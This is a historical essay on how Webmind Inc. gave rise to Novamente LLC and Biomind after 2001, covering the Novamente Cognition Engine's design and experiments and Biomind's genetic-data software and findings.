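# From Webmind Inc. to Novamente LLC and Biomind: what became of an early AGI start-up after 2001

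## What survived when Webmind Inc. closed in 2001?

Webmind Inc. was a New York software company that tried, from 1997 to 2001, to build a computer program with general intelligence. It ran out of money before the program worked. A small part of the staff carried its ideas into two new firms: Novamente LLC, which continued work on the general program, and Biomind LLC, which sold AI-based analysis of genetic data. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, co-founded Webmind and headed the other two. Most of the evidence about this transition comes from his own essays, mailing-list posts and résumés, several of which he wrote while looking for investors or work.

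In 2001, Goertzel's team called its goal "real AI". Researchers now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can handle a wide range of tasks and situations, whereas a chess program or a medical diagnosis program handles only one. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) wrote that he had started the project with a working definition of intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". This definition covers only a system's behavior, not what happens inside it. Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee and its director of research, had a stricter definition. He held that an intelligent system must be able to work and adapt without enough knowledge or resources. Such a system has limited memory and computing power, faces deadlines, and must guess when it cannot prove an answer. The team wanted its first version to converse in simple English,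 learn users' preferences, adjust its own settings and predict financial data. Goertzel expected later versions to rewrite their own source code and become much smarter than people.

### The psynet model

The design came from the psynet model, a theory of mind that Goertzel had worked out in four academic books before he started the company. The model treats a mind as a large population of agents, which in software are small programs that act partly on their own and exchange messages. Many of the agents look for patterns in the outside world or in other agents, and agents can create, change or destroy one another. They also pass attention to related agents, so activity spreads by association. In this model, a thought or feeling is a group of agents that keep one another in existence.

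Goertzel expected two kinds of order to emerge from all this activity: a hierarchy, in which general categories sit above particular ones, and a looser web of things that resemble or recall each other. Memory is finite, so the system has to discard most of what it observes and keep the generalizations, but it can recover some of what it lost by reasoning. For example, a mind that no longer remembers seeing birds fall can still infer that birds can fall from "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall." Some agents also have the task of recognizing the whole mind as a single pattern, and Goertzel identified these agents with the self.

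In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an essay dated a week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) admitted that the model mostly showed how not to build a thinking machine, and that he had struggled for years to turn it into a rigorous mathematical theory and failed. A 1994 prototype did little except exhaust the computer's memory. The company's own system, the Webmind AI Engine, was a Java program whose agents were nodes, which stood for things or concepts, and links, which stood for relations between them. It had about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link, and other agents moved among the nodes building new links.

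### A company of 130 people

In an early trade-press report, John Rogers dated the company's formation to early 1997, when it was called Intelligenesis Corp. The Wall Street analyst Lisa Pazer had come across a website about Goertzel's research and saw a use for it in finance. Goertzel counted six co-founders when the first money, enough for a few months, came from Pazer's family in early 1998. The founders planned to sell pieces of the unfinished AI Engine while they built the rest, first as a program that predicted financial markets from the news and later as tools for sorting and searching documents. They found many investors but only a few customers. In a résumé from about 2002, Goertzel said the company had raised roughly $21 million from private investors. It ended with large debts and small revenues, so the money was gone.

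At its largest the company had about 130 staff, of whom about 60 worked in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. The Brazilian office began with one student, Cassio Pennachin, who was 21 when he answered an online job advertisement in the late summer of 1998 and offered to work free for a month to prove himself. Goertzel let him keep hiring assistants, and in the fall of 1999 gave the office the job of rewriting the core of the AI Engine. As a result, many of the people who knew the code best were in Brazil when the money ran out.

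Webmind Inc. closed on April 2, 2001. An overseas media company had withdrawn from a funding deal after eight months of negotiation, and then much of a replacement round fell through when a scandal in the news affected one of the investors. The crash in technology stocks had also ruined many of the internet firms that might have bought the products. In its notice that month, Webmind Inc. blamed the media company's withdrawal. In his essay, Goertzel also blamed weak marketing, the lack of a product with wide appeal and the slow progress of the AI Engine, which had only just begun to run as a whole and ran far too slowly for anyone to teach it. By June he was telling possible investors in his next firm that Webmind "never had a credible business model". In the same message, he accepted substantial blame for the technical failures but only limited blame for the business ones.

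### Who stayed and who left

According to the April notice, a handful of New Yorkers and more than 30 Brazilian engineers were still working together. They worked without pay. Some lived on savings or a spouse's income, and others took jobs and worked on the project in the evenings and on weekends. Goertzel thought the machine was three-quarters finished, described the project as "basically a Brazilian pursuit" and considered moving to Brazil. But the group shrank quickly, and in late June he put it at about a dozen people.

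Its leaders needed other income too. The June plans listed Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, formerly Webmind's deputy chief technology officer, as a vice president while he was working as chief software architect at the biotech firm Proteometrics. Pennachin founded a Brazilian software consultancy, Vetta Technologies, and led a team that wrote data-analysis software for Proteometrics, according to the note on the editors of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*. The note does not date this work, but the connection may help explain why the group turned to biology. Pennachin later became chief technology officer of Novamente and Biomind, with Goertzel as chief executive of both.

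Other Webmind staff made separate plans. The New Zealand office planned to rebuild the company's document-sorting product and sell it independently. Some of the business staff talked of starting a consulting firm that would fit AI software into customers' systems. Two engineers had found the AI Engine too complicated and wanted to build their own thinking machines. One went home to Bulgaria to build his, which he expected to take three months, and the other planned to work on his while wandering around Europe.

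The market-prediction software also left the company, going to a small hedge fund with its own backers. Goertzel wrote in June that others would own the code, although he had invented a good bit of the technology. Its performance is hard to judge. In its April notice, the company claimed a healthy profit during the market turmoil, but in his June message Goertzel described the record as eleven months of paper trading, meaning simulated trades with no money at stake. In a much later CV, he listed the program as in use at a firm called Advanced Prediction Corp.

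### The rights to the designs and code

The engineers who stayed wanted to keep using designs and code that belonged to a bankrupt company. In April, Webmind's management expected to liquidate the company under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code. By June, it planned to reorganize under court protection through Chapter 11, with the terms settled in advance. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a message to a mailing list on June 23, Goertzel (2001) wrote that he expected Andy Siciliano, Webmind's former chief executive, to bid for the company's intellectual property together with "a certain large firm", which he did not name. He thought there would probably be no other bidders. Goertzel's team had agreed to give the new owners a percentage of its own start-up in return for the right to use Webmind's designs and code. The two sides were still negotiating the percentage and could not finish until the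 bankruptcy was complete.

No available evidence shows that this deal closed. *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), a hostile blog post and a weak source, quotes Goertzel as writing in about 2001 that the bankruptcy process "is not done yet". In February 2002 he described Novamente LLC as the owner of the Novamente codebase and did not mention a license or an outside stake. This is consistent with a deal that was completed, was abandoned, or no longer mattered.

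The third possibility is plausible because the team was writing new code. Goertzel told investors in June that the team had more use for Webmind's designs than for most of its code, since it was rebuilding the system in C with a different architecture. But some of the C code may date from Webmind's last weeks, because only a week after the closure he had reported a C version of the engine's core processes, about 5,000 lines long. New code would also not by itself have settled who owned the designs.

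A patent offers one weak outside check. Goertzel and Pazer applied in 1998 to patent their way of predicting markets from news, under the title *Method of numerical times series prediction based on non-numerical time series*. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* dates the grant to March 11, 2003, almost two years after the company closed. Google Patents still lists Intelligenesis as the owner, though it warns that such entries may be wrong, and gives the patent's status as expired for a fee-related reason. The listing therefore shows no sign that a buyer registered a purchase. But the patent covers market prediction, which the Novamente group had already given up, and it reveals little about the terms on which that group used the AI Engine.

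### Which firm came first

The successor group went through several names in under a year. The first, "Webmind Diehards, LLC", appears under Goertzel's name on a technical paper of May 31, 2001. In that paper, *Inferring Genetic Regulatory Networks from Microarray Data with the Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) proposed using the old company's software to work out which genes control which others, using data from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a sample at once. He wrote it for Webmind insiders who knew a lot about the AI but not much about genetics.

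Three weeks later, the firm seeking investors was called Cognitive Bioscience, and its technology was called "Biomind". Goertzel's résumé of about 2002 dates Biomind LLC to July 2001 and describes it as an "as-yet unfunded" venture. His later CV gives 2002 as the year he started there. The résumé is more reliable, since he wrote it within about a year of the event.

Novamente LLC's founding is harder to date. LittleSis' *Ben Goertzel had a position (Former CEO) at Novamente LLC*, which reproduces his own employment record, dates his time there from May 2001. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) gives 2001 without a month. Yet in his long June appeal to investors, Goertzel called Cognitive Bioscience "my new firm" and offered a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, as an option for anyone who preferred to donate to pure research. He did not mention Novamente, which is odd if the LLC already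 existed. Perhaps the May date belongs to Webmind Diehards, and Novamente was a later name for the same group, but no document confirms this.

Given this order of events, the term "spin-off", which normally means a business that starts inside an existing company and then leaves it, fits Biomind's software fairly well but fits the companies badly. Goertzel described Biomind's technology in June 2001 as an application of the Webmind AI Engine, and he wrote on his résumé that the Novamente system underlay the Biomind work. But when he listed the possible successor businesses on April 9, none of them had to do with biology. The gene-data plan was on paper about eight weeks after Webmind closed, and by June the biology firm was the main venture, with profits that he intended to use to pay for AGI research. Biomind and Novamente are better described as sister companies with the same leaders and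 a common technical base.

By early 2002 the AGI project was called Novamente. In *New Novamente team members sought*, a post of February 28, Goertzel (2002) counted eight people on the team: two in Albuquerque, where he had a research post at the University of New Mexico, one in New York and five in Brazil. They divided their time between AGI and data-mining products they hoped to sell. At its largest, the AI Engine team at Webmind had 45 people according to this post, or 50 according to the count he gave in April 2001, and Goertzel had come to think that was too many. He wanted five to ten more people for Novamente, who he thought could cut the remaining work from three to five years down to one or two. He could offer them shares but no salary. Several people had tried to join during the previous year, and he wrote that one had "partly succeeded".

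## How did the Novamente Cognition Engine differ from Webmind, and how far did it get?

The Novamente Cognition Engine (NCE) was Novamente LLC's attempt to build the thinking machine that Webmind Inc. had left unfinished. It stored knowledge much as the Webmind AI Engine had, but its design used only a few hundred processes to work on that knowledge, instead of Webmind's millions of small active programs. By 2006 the NCE could learn simple games such as fetch in a simulated world. It still lacked parts that Goertzel considered essential, and no available evidence shows that the company finished it.

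### The faults in AI Engine 0.5

Webmind's engineers completed version 0.5 of the AI Engine at the start of 2001, about three months before the company closed. It was the first version in which all the modules ran together, and it spread millions of nodes and billions of links over many machines. Goertzel described two faults. The engine had hundreds of parameters, which controlled such things as how speculative its reasoning was, and they affected one another in complex ways. It was also hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously, and it used too much memory. The slowness made the parameters harder to tune, because finding good settings takes many trial runs.

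The system had grown to more than 750,000 lines of Java. As a first remedy, one of the Brazilian engineers rewrote its core processes in 5,000 lines of C, a language that gives programmers closer control of the machine. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the Java did other jobs, such as balancing work among machines and reading settings from files, and Goertzel expected to keep it. He predicted that changes like the C rewrite would make the system several orders of magnitude faster.

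The team then did more than speed up the core. In February 2002, Goertzel wrote that it had rethought its approach "from scratch" in light of what went wrong at Webmind. The new system scheduled work and managed memory differently, and it had a different way of connecting knowledge of facts with knowledge of how to do things.

### From active nodes to a shared store

In Webmind, each node was a separate program. The node for New York, for example, was a software agent that did some of the system's thinking. This design followed the psynet model closely, but a medium-sized installation needed millions of agents. In a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence* that dates from about 2004, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that the design had proved hard to tune and optimize.

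The NCE's nodes and links, which the designers called Atoms, are mostly passive data. Each machine keeps them in a table with indexes for finding them quickly. The thinking is the job of separate processes called MindAgents. One draws inferences, another groups similar concepts, and another updates the importance of each Atom. They take turns:

1. A control program, the Mind OS, picks the next MindAgent in a circular queue.
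2. That MindAgent selects some Atoms, then changes them or adds new ones.
3. After a brief period, it gives up the processor.
4. The next MindAgent works on the updated table, so it can use whatever the previous one added.

On a computer with several processors, the Mind OS can run several MindAgents at once, unless a fixed list of exclusions rules out the combination.

This suits ordinary computers because a processor can run only one or a few streams of instructions at a time. A million supposedly independent agents have to take turns, and the computer spends time and memory switching between them and delivering their messages. A single process that works through a compact table avoids most of that overhead. Goertzel and Pennachin said the NCE was about 1,000 times faster than Webmind and used about a hundredth of the memory. They gave no benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the gain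 came from the new control scheme and how much from leaving Java. If the speed figure is right, the gain was enough to fix the slowness of version 0.5, but the problem of the settings remained. The NCE had an optimizer that could adjust them, but the MindAgent that would keep them in balance as the system ran was still only a plan.

The NCE kept much of Webmind, including many of its thought processes, but had a couple dozen types of node and link, compared with more than 100 in Webmind. A link might record that New York is a megalopolis, or only that New York is somehow related to immigration. A link could also join more than two things or point to another link, which let the system store statements about statements. Each Atom had a truth value, consisting of a probability and the amount of evidence behind it, and an attention value, which guided how much processor time the Atom got and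 whether it stayed in memory.

The theory also kept the psynet model's agents, which Goertzel and Pennachin expected to emerge as "maps", groups of Atoms that tend to become active together. They called this separation between the theory's agents and the program's parts a compromise for efficiency. It made the agents harder to inspect, because an engineer can print out the table of Atoms but needs advanced pattern recognition to discover which maps exist. Goertzel (2007) thought that attention to emergent structures, such as the self and reflective awareness, set Novamente apart from other AGI projects. The experiments he and his colleagues reported tested much simpler abilities.

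The system also needed a way to decide what to remember and what to think about. Goertzel, in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, a paper for a 2006 workshop, proposed a small economy. Each Atom holds one currency that pays for its place in memory and another that pays for immediate attention. In each cycle, its memory balance changes like this:

new balance = old balance − (rent × memory used) + (fee × number of uses) + rewards

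Suppose the rent is 2 per unit of memory, the fee is 3, and an Atom takes up one unit. If MindAgents use the Atom once, it gains 1, and if they ignore it, it loses 2. When memory runs short, the system deletes the Atoms with the lowest balances. Atoms cannot exchange one currency for the other, so a long record of usefulness does not give a fact immediate attention.

### Reasoning with uncertain statements

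*Novamente* (Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin, 2004) describes a design with two main algorithms. Probabilistic Term Logic (PTL), later developed into Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), draws conclusions from uncertain links. The Bayesian Optimization Algorithm (BOA) searches for useful patterns and small programs.

PTL's deduction rule takes a link from A to B and a link from B to C, and estimates the strength of a link from A to C. If P(B|A) is the probability that something is a B given that it is an A, the rule is:

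P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + [1 − P(B|A)] × [P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)] / [1 − P(B)]

The first part covers the As that are Bs, and the rest covers the As that are not. For example, suppose half the animals in a zoo are birds, so P(B) = 0.5, and 60% of the animals can fly, so P(C) = 0.6. Among the birds, 90% can fly, so P(C|B) = 0.9. In one enclosure, 80% of the animals are birds, so P(B|A) = 0.8. Flying birds make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the zoo. The other fliers make up the remaining 0.15, which is 30% of the animals that are not birds. The estimated share of animals in the enclosure that can fly is therefore (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78.

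This calculation assumes that, among birds and among non-birds, being in the enclosure is independent of being able to fly. If the birds in the enclosure are penguins, the assumption is false and 0.78 is far too high. The logic also includes riskier kinds of inference. For example, it can combine "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" to infer, with low confidence, that birds are black.

PTL resembles the logic of Pei Wang, whose ideas had shaped Webmind's reasoning, in that both attach two numbers to a statement. But in his chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang argued that probability theory is inconsistent with his assumption of scarce knowledge and resources. In his system, the first number is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The second is normally w/(w + 1), where w is the total amount of evidence. Nine supporting cases out of ten give 0.9 and about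 0.91, while a single supporting case gives 1 and 0.5. Both numbers depend only on the system's experience. PTL's deduction rule also needs values for P(B) and P(C), which a system with little experience may have to guess.

### Searching for programs

BOA is useful when there are too many possible solutions to try them all. Suppose the task is to find the best combination of settings for 30 on/off switches, out of about a billion. The program scores perhaps 1,000 random combinations, keeps the better ones, and builds a statistical model of them, which might record that switch 7 is usually on when switch 3 is on. It then draws new combinations from the model, scores them, replaces the weakest old ones with them, and repeats the process. Simpler evolutionary methods mix pieces of good solutions at random, so they often break up switch settings that work only together.

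The Novamente team extended BOA from strings of switches to small programs, which vary in length and branch like trees. Programs are harder to search because two that look different may do the same thing, and a tiny change can make a good one useless. Moshe Looks developed a method called MOSES for this problem in his 2006 doctoral thesis at Washington University. MOSES takes one promising program at a time and rewrites it in a standard form, which removes many redundant variants. It then lists small changes to that program, such as an extra condition or a different operation, and treats each as a switch. Using statistical modeling like BOA's, it searches for the best combination of switches, and the result can become the starting point for another round.

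### What was running and what was still a plan

In his February 2002 post, Goertzel estimated that the team had built about 20% of the system. It ran only on Linux and could do some interesting data mining, but he admitted that it did little that resembled real AI. He still claimed that the finished system would be able to start a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it, perhaps within days or months, as each version of an AI designs a better one. The claim rested on a design in an unpublished 300-page manuscript, since the program had done nothing of the kind.

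He had forecast that the existing team would need three to five years, which meant finishing in 2005–2007. Around 2004, Goertzel and Pennachin called the system "completely designed and partially implemented" and estimated another one to two years of programming, followed by a period of teaching. That was consistent with the earlier forecast, but major parts were still missing in 2006. The table compares their description from around 2004 with Goertzel's from 2006.

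| Part of the system | About 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Basic inference running; inference about more complex statements planned | PLN running, with crude control over which inferences to try |
| Learning | Pattern learning running; learning of procedures planned | MOSES running, but not fully integrated with PLN |
| Carrying out learned procedures | Planned | Running in a simulated world |
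| Allocating attention | Basic version running | Economic version an incomplete prototype |
| Understanding language | Not implemented | A separate program translated English sentences into links |
| Use of several machines | Designed, but running on one | Designed, but running on one |

In the last respect, the NCE was behind Webmind, whose version 0.5 had run across many machines.

### Teaching the system in AGISim

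Webmind's team had come to believe that an AI would have to learn like a child, by acting in a world it shared with its teachers. The team designed a "Baby Webmind" that would handle files and directories, but had not got this part working when the company closed. Novamente pursued the same idea with AGISim, a three-dimensional simulated world similar to a video game, in which the NCE controlled a humanoid figure.

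In *Probabilistic Logic Based Reinforcement Learning of Simple Embodied Behaviors* (2007), Goertzel, Heljakka and colleagues reported teaching the figure to play fetch. The system looked for recurring patterns in what it perceived and used PLN to work out which actions would bring a reward. The teachers gave partial rewards along the way, so the figure could learn without first completing a whole game by luck. The researchers deliberately left out evolutionary learning and the attention economy to see what PLN could do with little help. The experiment therefore supports PLN as a way to learn simple behavior, but it hardly tests Novamente's central idea that general intelligence would come from many processes working together.

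Another experiment combined more of the parts. MOSES examined examples of objects near one another in AGISim and learned the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. The team then typed in English sentences about which countries are near each other, and a separate language program turned them into links. From the statements that China is near Korea and somewhat near Pakistan, PLN concluded that Korea is slightly near Pakistan. The system had transferred a rule from simulated objects to geography, a modest form of generalization. But it had not learned English, and Goertzel described this way of feeding in knowledge as "cheating".

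The team also tried the NCE on tag, on matching words to objects, and on the A-not-B task, a test from child psychology. In it, an experimenter repeatedly hides an object in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another. Young infants tend to keep looking in the first place. Goertzel wrote that the NCE could do these tasks "in various cases" and expected it to do them reliably later, but he gave no success rates. He thought it would need the attention economy and a closer connection between PLN and MOSES to get beyond the level of an infant.

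### The Easter egg hunt

Goertzel used a harder game, an Easter egg hunt, to explain how the finished system should work. The NCE had never played it, and he accepted that skeptics might regard his account as "highly technical science fiction". Over many rounds, the characters take turns hiding eggs while the others search. The system would record who found each egg and where. MOSES might detect that short characters are especially good at finding eggs under the couch, and PLN could extend this to other low places. With further reasoning, the system might infer that moving an object can reveal an egg, and it would turn this idea into a search procedure.

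Goertzel defended the exercise by arguing that designers must plan how the parts of an AGI will work together before they build them. He also supposed that a system able to hunt eggs robustly, adaptively and with social awareness would already have every basic mechanism needed for science. The example is no evidence for this, because he chose each helpful step himself. In a real game, the system would have to pick those steps out of a huge number of useless ones, and the example doesn't show how long that would take. Webmind's developers had also believed that its parts fitted together neatly, but then found that the assembled system was too slow to teach.

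### Outside assessments

In 2002 Goertzel wrote that nobody outside the project knew enough about the Novamente design to assess it, and newcomers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the documents. In 2006 he said that the main obstacle to publishing a full technical account was the risk that someone would use the design to build a dangerous human-level AI.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, included Novamente in a survey for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004) compared 15 systems or groups of tools by the kinds of learning, reasoning and knowledge they supported. Rolfe and Haugh placed Novamente among nine "new systems", designs that generally had few users and might not yet exist as working software. They wrote that it offered "a very general integrated model" with concepts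 and components that other systems could use, and described two other entries, SAGE and Panalogy, in almost the same words. Goertzel supplied the information for Novamente's assessment, as other developers did for theirs, and the survey reports no independent test of the software. The survey is evidence that defense researchers considered the design worth including, but it is little evidence of how well the NCE worked. Biomind used one part of the NCE, the Mind OS, in its products, which is better evidence that at least that part was usable.

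### From Novamente to Hyperon

The NCE's design passed into OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008, and then into Hyperon, a later rewrite of OpenCog. Goertzel described Hyperon in a 2023 preprint with co-authors including Matthew Iklé and Andre Senna, who had also worked on the fetch experiment. Hyperon again uses a shared store of linked knowledge that different processes can work on. It also has its own programming language, MeTTa, whose programs can be kept in the same store as the knowledge.

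Research connected with Hyperon continued in 2025. *Intensional Inheritance Between Concepts* (2025) draws on the 2008 book about PLN and the Hyperon preprint. *ActPC-Geom* (2025) proposes a way to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and cites related work on a possible "cognitive kernel" for Hyperon. The use of neural networks is a change of direction, since Goertzel had insisted in 2006 that the NCE's store of knowledge was not a neural network. Both works are mainly theoretical, and neither reports a finished Hyperon system with general intelligence.

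## What did Biomind build, and what did it find?

Biomind LLC built web-based software that searched genetic data for patterns. Its researchers and their partners used similar methods to study brain aging, lymphoma, prostate cancer, chronic fatigue syndrome and Parkinson's disease. Some of their rules classified samples accurately, but most of the sample sets were small, and there is no available evidence that an independent group confirmed any of the disease findings in new patients. The business started much more slowly than Goertzel had told investors it would.

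### Many measurements and few patients

Microarrays measure gene activity through messenger RNA, which carries an active gene's instructions to the parts of the cell that make proteins. Each array has thousands of spots, each holding DNA strands that match one gene. Researchers add a fluorescent label to the RNA from a tissue sample and wash it over the array. The RNA sticks to the spots it matches, so a brighter spot indicates a more active gene. Biomind also analyzed data on single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people differ by one DNA letter.

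Studies of both kinds often have far more measurements than patients. Suppose researchers compare five sick people with five healthy ones and record whether each of 16,000 genes is on or off. Even if every reading were random, like a coin toss, each gene would have a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 31 genes would do so by luck. A program that relied on one of them would look perfect in this study but fail on new patients. This error is called overfitting. Researchers usually check for it by testing the program on samples that weren't used to train it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the samples into ten parts, train the program on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested it on every part.

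Microarray readings are also noisy. In *Inferring Genetic Regulatory Patterns with Integrative AI* (2002), Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues wrote that chemical impurities could make silent genes look moderately active, and that DNA could bind to strands that only roughly matched it. Repeating an experiment to check the readings was expensive, so laboratories rarely did it.

### The plan of June 2001

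When Goertzel wrote to possible investors in June 2001, the firm was still called Cognitive Bioscience. Its mission was to "dominate the market" for software that analyzed the activity of genes and proteins. It planned three products. Biomind Workbench, for individual biologists, would cost several thousand dollars. The Bioknowledge Management System and Biomind Pattern Finder would together give large organizations a database and data-mining system for a six-figure price, usually with some customization.

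Goertzel wanted $1 million, which he thought would make the firm profitable within about a year, and would accept investments as small as $1,000. His short-term goal was $100,000, enough to pay six Brazilian engineers for six months. He would take no pay from this money. The engineers would spend the first four months building a prototype to show to venture capitalists and drug companies. If funding began on August 1, the first product would go on sale on February 1, 2002. He expected revenue of $20–80 million or more in 2003.

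That forecast was very ambitious for a dozen people with no product. To reach $20 million in a year, they would have had to sell 2,500 copies of Workbench at $8,000 each or 100 of the large systems at $200,000 each. Goertzel argued that the market was open because he saw only two serious and somewhat established competitors, Silicon Genetics and Spotfire, and thought their methods were old-fashioned and hard for biologists to use. But he did not estimate in his message how many laboratories would buy such software.

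He also had a scientific reason for choosing biology. An AI needs a rich supply of data to learn from, and without robotic senses it could not learn from the ordinary physical world. Goertzel considered financial data flawed for this purpose and computer code a very poor place to start. Molecular biology offered large amounts of varied data, most of which required no human common sense to understand. By mid-2002, he planned to start experiments in which a "baby AI" would talk with people about genes and proteins.

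The drawback is that people often cannot tell whether an AI's conclusions about genes are right. In *Evaluation of a machine learning tool* (2003), Joel Pitt, a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, described Biomind's attempts to work out which genes control which others. He explained that nobody had a complete real gene network to check such results against, so researchers tested their methods on simulated ones. There is no available evidence that Biomind built the baby AI, and by 2006 Goertzel's team was teaching the NCE in a simulated physical world instead.

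The funding was also late, and Goertzel's résumé of about 2002 still described Biomind as unfunded. In May 2002, three months after the planned launch, Goertzel and colleagues described a command-line program called RNI Miner, which searched for genes whose activity predicted the later activity of other genes. They tried it on yeast data of a kind that covered more than 6,000 genes at only about 15 points in time. They still had to turn the program into a web product, which they planned to call the Biomind Genetic Network Analyzer. No available evidence shows that revenue in 2003 came close to the forecast.

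### ArrayGenius and GeneGenius

By 2007 Biomind was selling two web services, ArrayGenius for microarray data and GeneGenius for SNP data. The program of that year's AAAI conference, *The Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, listed them under "Deployed Applications" rather than "Emerging Applications". This suggests that the services were in use, but it does not show how many customers they had or how well they worked.

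In *Biomind ArrayGenius and GeneGenius*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2007) described the main difficulty as making machine learning usable by the average biologist. They thought machine learning could often reveal more than standard statistics, but biologists rarely used it because it was complicated and obscure. They also concluded that many of the obstacles they met in building, maintaining and selling the services would face anyone selling complex AI products for complex problems.

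By 2002, the team had run into part of this problem when it found that the most significant patterns in a dataset could be the hardest to understand. Biologists needed patterns that would help them choose their next experiments, so they had no use for ones that made no sense to them. The team therefore developed simple tables in which users could fill in some entries and let the software find the rest. Other companies were also trying to make analysis easier. Constans's *Array Analysis Online* described GeneSifter.Net, a rival web service for researchers with little computer expertise. Biomind differed mainly in its AI methods, which biologists found hard to follow.

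### From good rules to groups of genes

The microarray method begins with samples from two groups, such as tumors and healthy tissue, and a list of measurements for each sample. The measurements can be the activity levels of single genes or the average levels for the genes in a category of the Gene Ontology, a catalog of what genes do. An average can show that a whole process, such as DNA repair, differs between the groups even when no single gene differs clearly.

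The software then uses genetic programming to find rules that tell the groups apart. It starts with random formulas, keeps the better ones, and makes new formulas by swapping parts between them and changing some parts at random. In Novamente's version, a formula that misclassifies n samples scores 1/(1 + n), so a perfect formula scores 1 and one with four errors scores 0.2. ArrayGenius also used kernel methods. The best known of these, the support vector machine, treats each sample as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. Support vector machines are fast and often accurate, but their results are harder to interpret than a short rule.

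Biomind's researchers kept many good rules instead of just the best one, and then asked which genes the rules used together. They called this approach MUTIC, and Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2007), in *Application of MUTIC to the exploration of gene expression data*, applied it to prostate cancer. To see how it works, suppose the search finds four good rules. Two use genes A and B, one uses A and C, and one uses C and D. The similarity between two genes is:

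similarity = rules that use both genes / √(rules that use the first × rules that use the second)

For A and B this is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. It is about 0.41 for A and C, and about 0.71 for C and D. The software keeps each gene's strongest link and groups connected genes, so it would put A with B and C with D.

Ordinary clustering groups genes whose activity rises and falls together, so it can miss more complicated relationships, such as a gene that is highly active only when two others are. A rule can capture these relationships, but genes that appear in the same rules do not necessarily interact in the body. They may simply be useful together for telling the groups apart.

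A variant called MOBRA compares genes by which other genes appear with them in the rules. Two genes that carry the same information may never appear together, because a short rule needs only one of them. MOBRA can still group them if they tend to appear with the same other genes.

### Brain aging and lymphoma

In *Clustering Gene Expression Data via Mining Ensembles Of Classification Rules* (2007), Looks, Goertzel and colleagues tested both variants on data that other researchers had published. They replaced genetic programming with MOSES, Looks's method for evolving small programs, because genetic programming tends to produce bloated rules containing genes that contribute little. One dataset had brain samples from 19 people, aged either under 42 or over 72. The other had 77 lymphoma samples, 58 of one type and 19 of another. The researchers reduced each dataset to the 50 genes that differed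 most between its groups, and recorded only whether each gene was above or below its median activity.

In ten-fold cross-validation, the rules were 95.3% accurate for the brain samples and 94.6% for lymphoma, where always guessing the more common lymphoma would be right 75% of the time. But Looks and colleagues did not say whether they chose the 50 genes before setting the test samples aside. If they chose the genes first, the test samples influenced that choice, and accuracy on new patients would probably be lower.

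The researchers were more interested in the groups of genes. They scored each group by how similar its members were to one another and how far they were from genes outside the group. The table shows the score of the best group that each method found.

| Method | Aging brain | Lymphoma |
|---|---|---|
| MUTIC | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| MOBRA | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary clustering, original data | 0.0045 | 0.20 |
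| Ordinary clustering, low values set to zero | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The last row shows the better result from two ways of choosing which values to set to zero. On the original brain data, MUTIC's score was more than 100 times that of ordinary clustering. Looks and colleagues recognized that this comparison was unfair, because their method produced lists of ones and zeros, and such data score higher on this measure. With low values set to zero, MUTIC was about twice as good as ordinary clustering on the brain data and 1.5 times as good on lymphoma, while MOBRA had almost no advantage on lymphoma.

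Some of the groups matched known biology. In the lymphoma data, MUTIC grouped five genes involved in glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar for energy, which researchers already knew was altered in cancer. In the brain data, both variants found genes that restrain programmed cell death. Many other groups had no statistically significant link to any known process. The matches suggest that the method was finding something real, but they are not evidence of a new discovery. Looks and colleagues wrote that the true test would be whether it led researchers to useful new interpretations across many datasets.

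### Chronic fatigue syndrome

In *Combinations of single nucleotide polymorphisms in neuroendocrine effector and receptor genes*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2006) asked whether combinations of SNPs could predict chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness of persistent and disabling fatigue. They used data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 43 patients and 58 people without the illness. They searched systematically for rules that required several SNPs to have particular values, instead of evolving the rules.

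The best rules classified 77 of the 101 people correctly, or about 76%. Guessing that everyone was healthy would have been right for 57% of them. The rules identified 28 of the 43 patients and wrongly classified nine of the 58 healthy people as patients. The genes that mattered most were TPH2 and COMT, which affect chemical signaling in the brain, and NR3C1, which carries the instructions for a stress-hormone receptor.

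Goertzel and colleagues found it telling that only 28 of several million possible SNPs could predict the illness this well, and concluded that it had a genetic component. But *A comparison of classification methods for predicting Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Huang, Hsu and Lin, 2009) describes the CDC panel as only 42 SNPs in ten genes, all involved in brain signaling or hormones. Picking 28 useful SNPs from 42 is much less striking.

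Huang and colleagues also tried other methods on the CDC data, this time with 55 patients and 54 controls. They measured how often a method would rank a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under repeated cross-validation, the average results ranged from 0.50 to 0.70. One of the two best methods used only eight SNPs and correctly identified 64% of patients and 63% of controls. These results suggest the data contained at most a modest signal.

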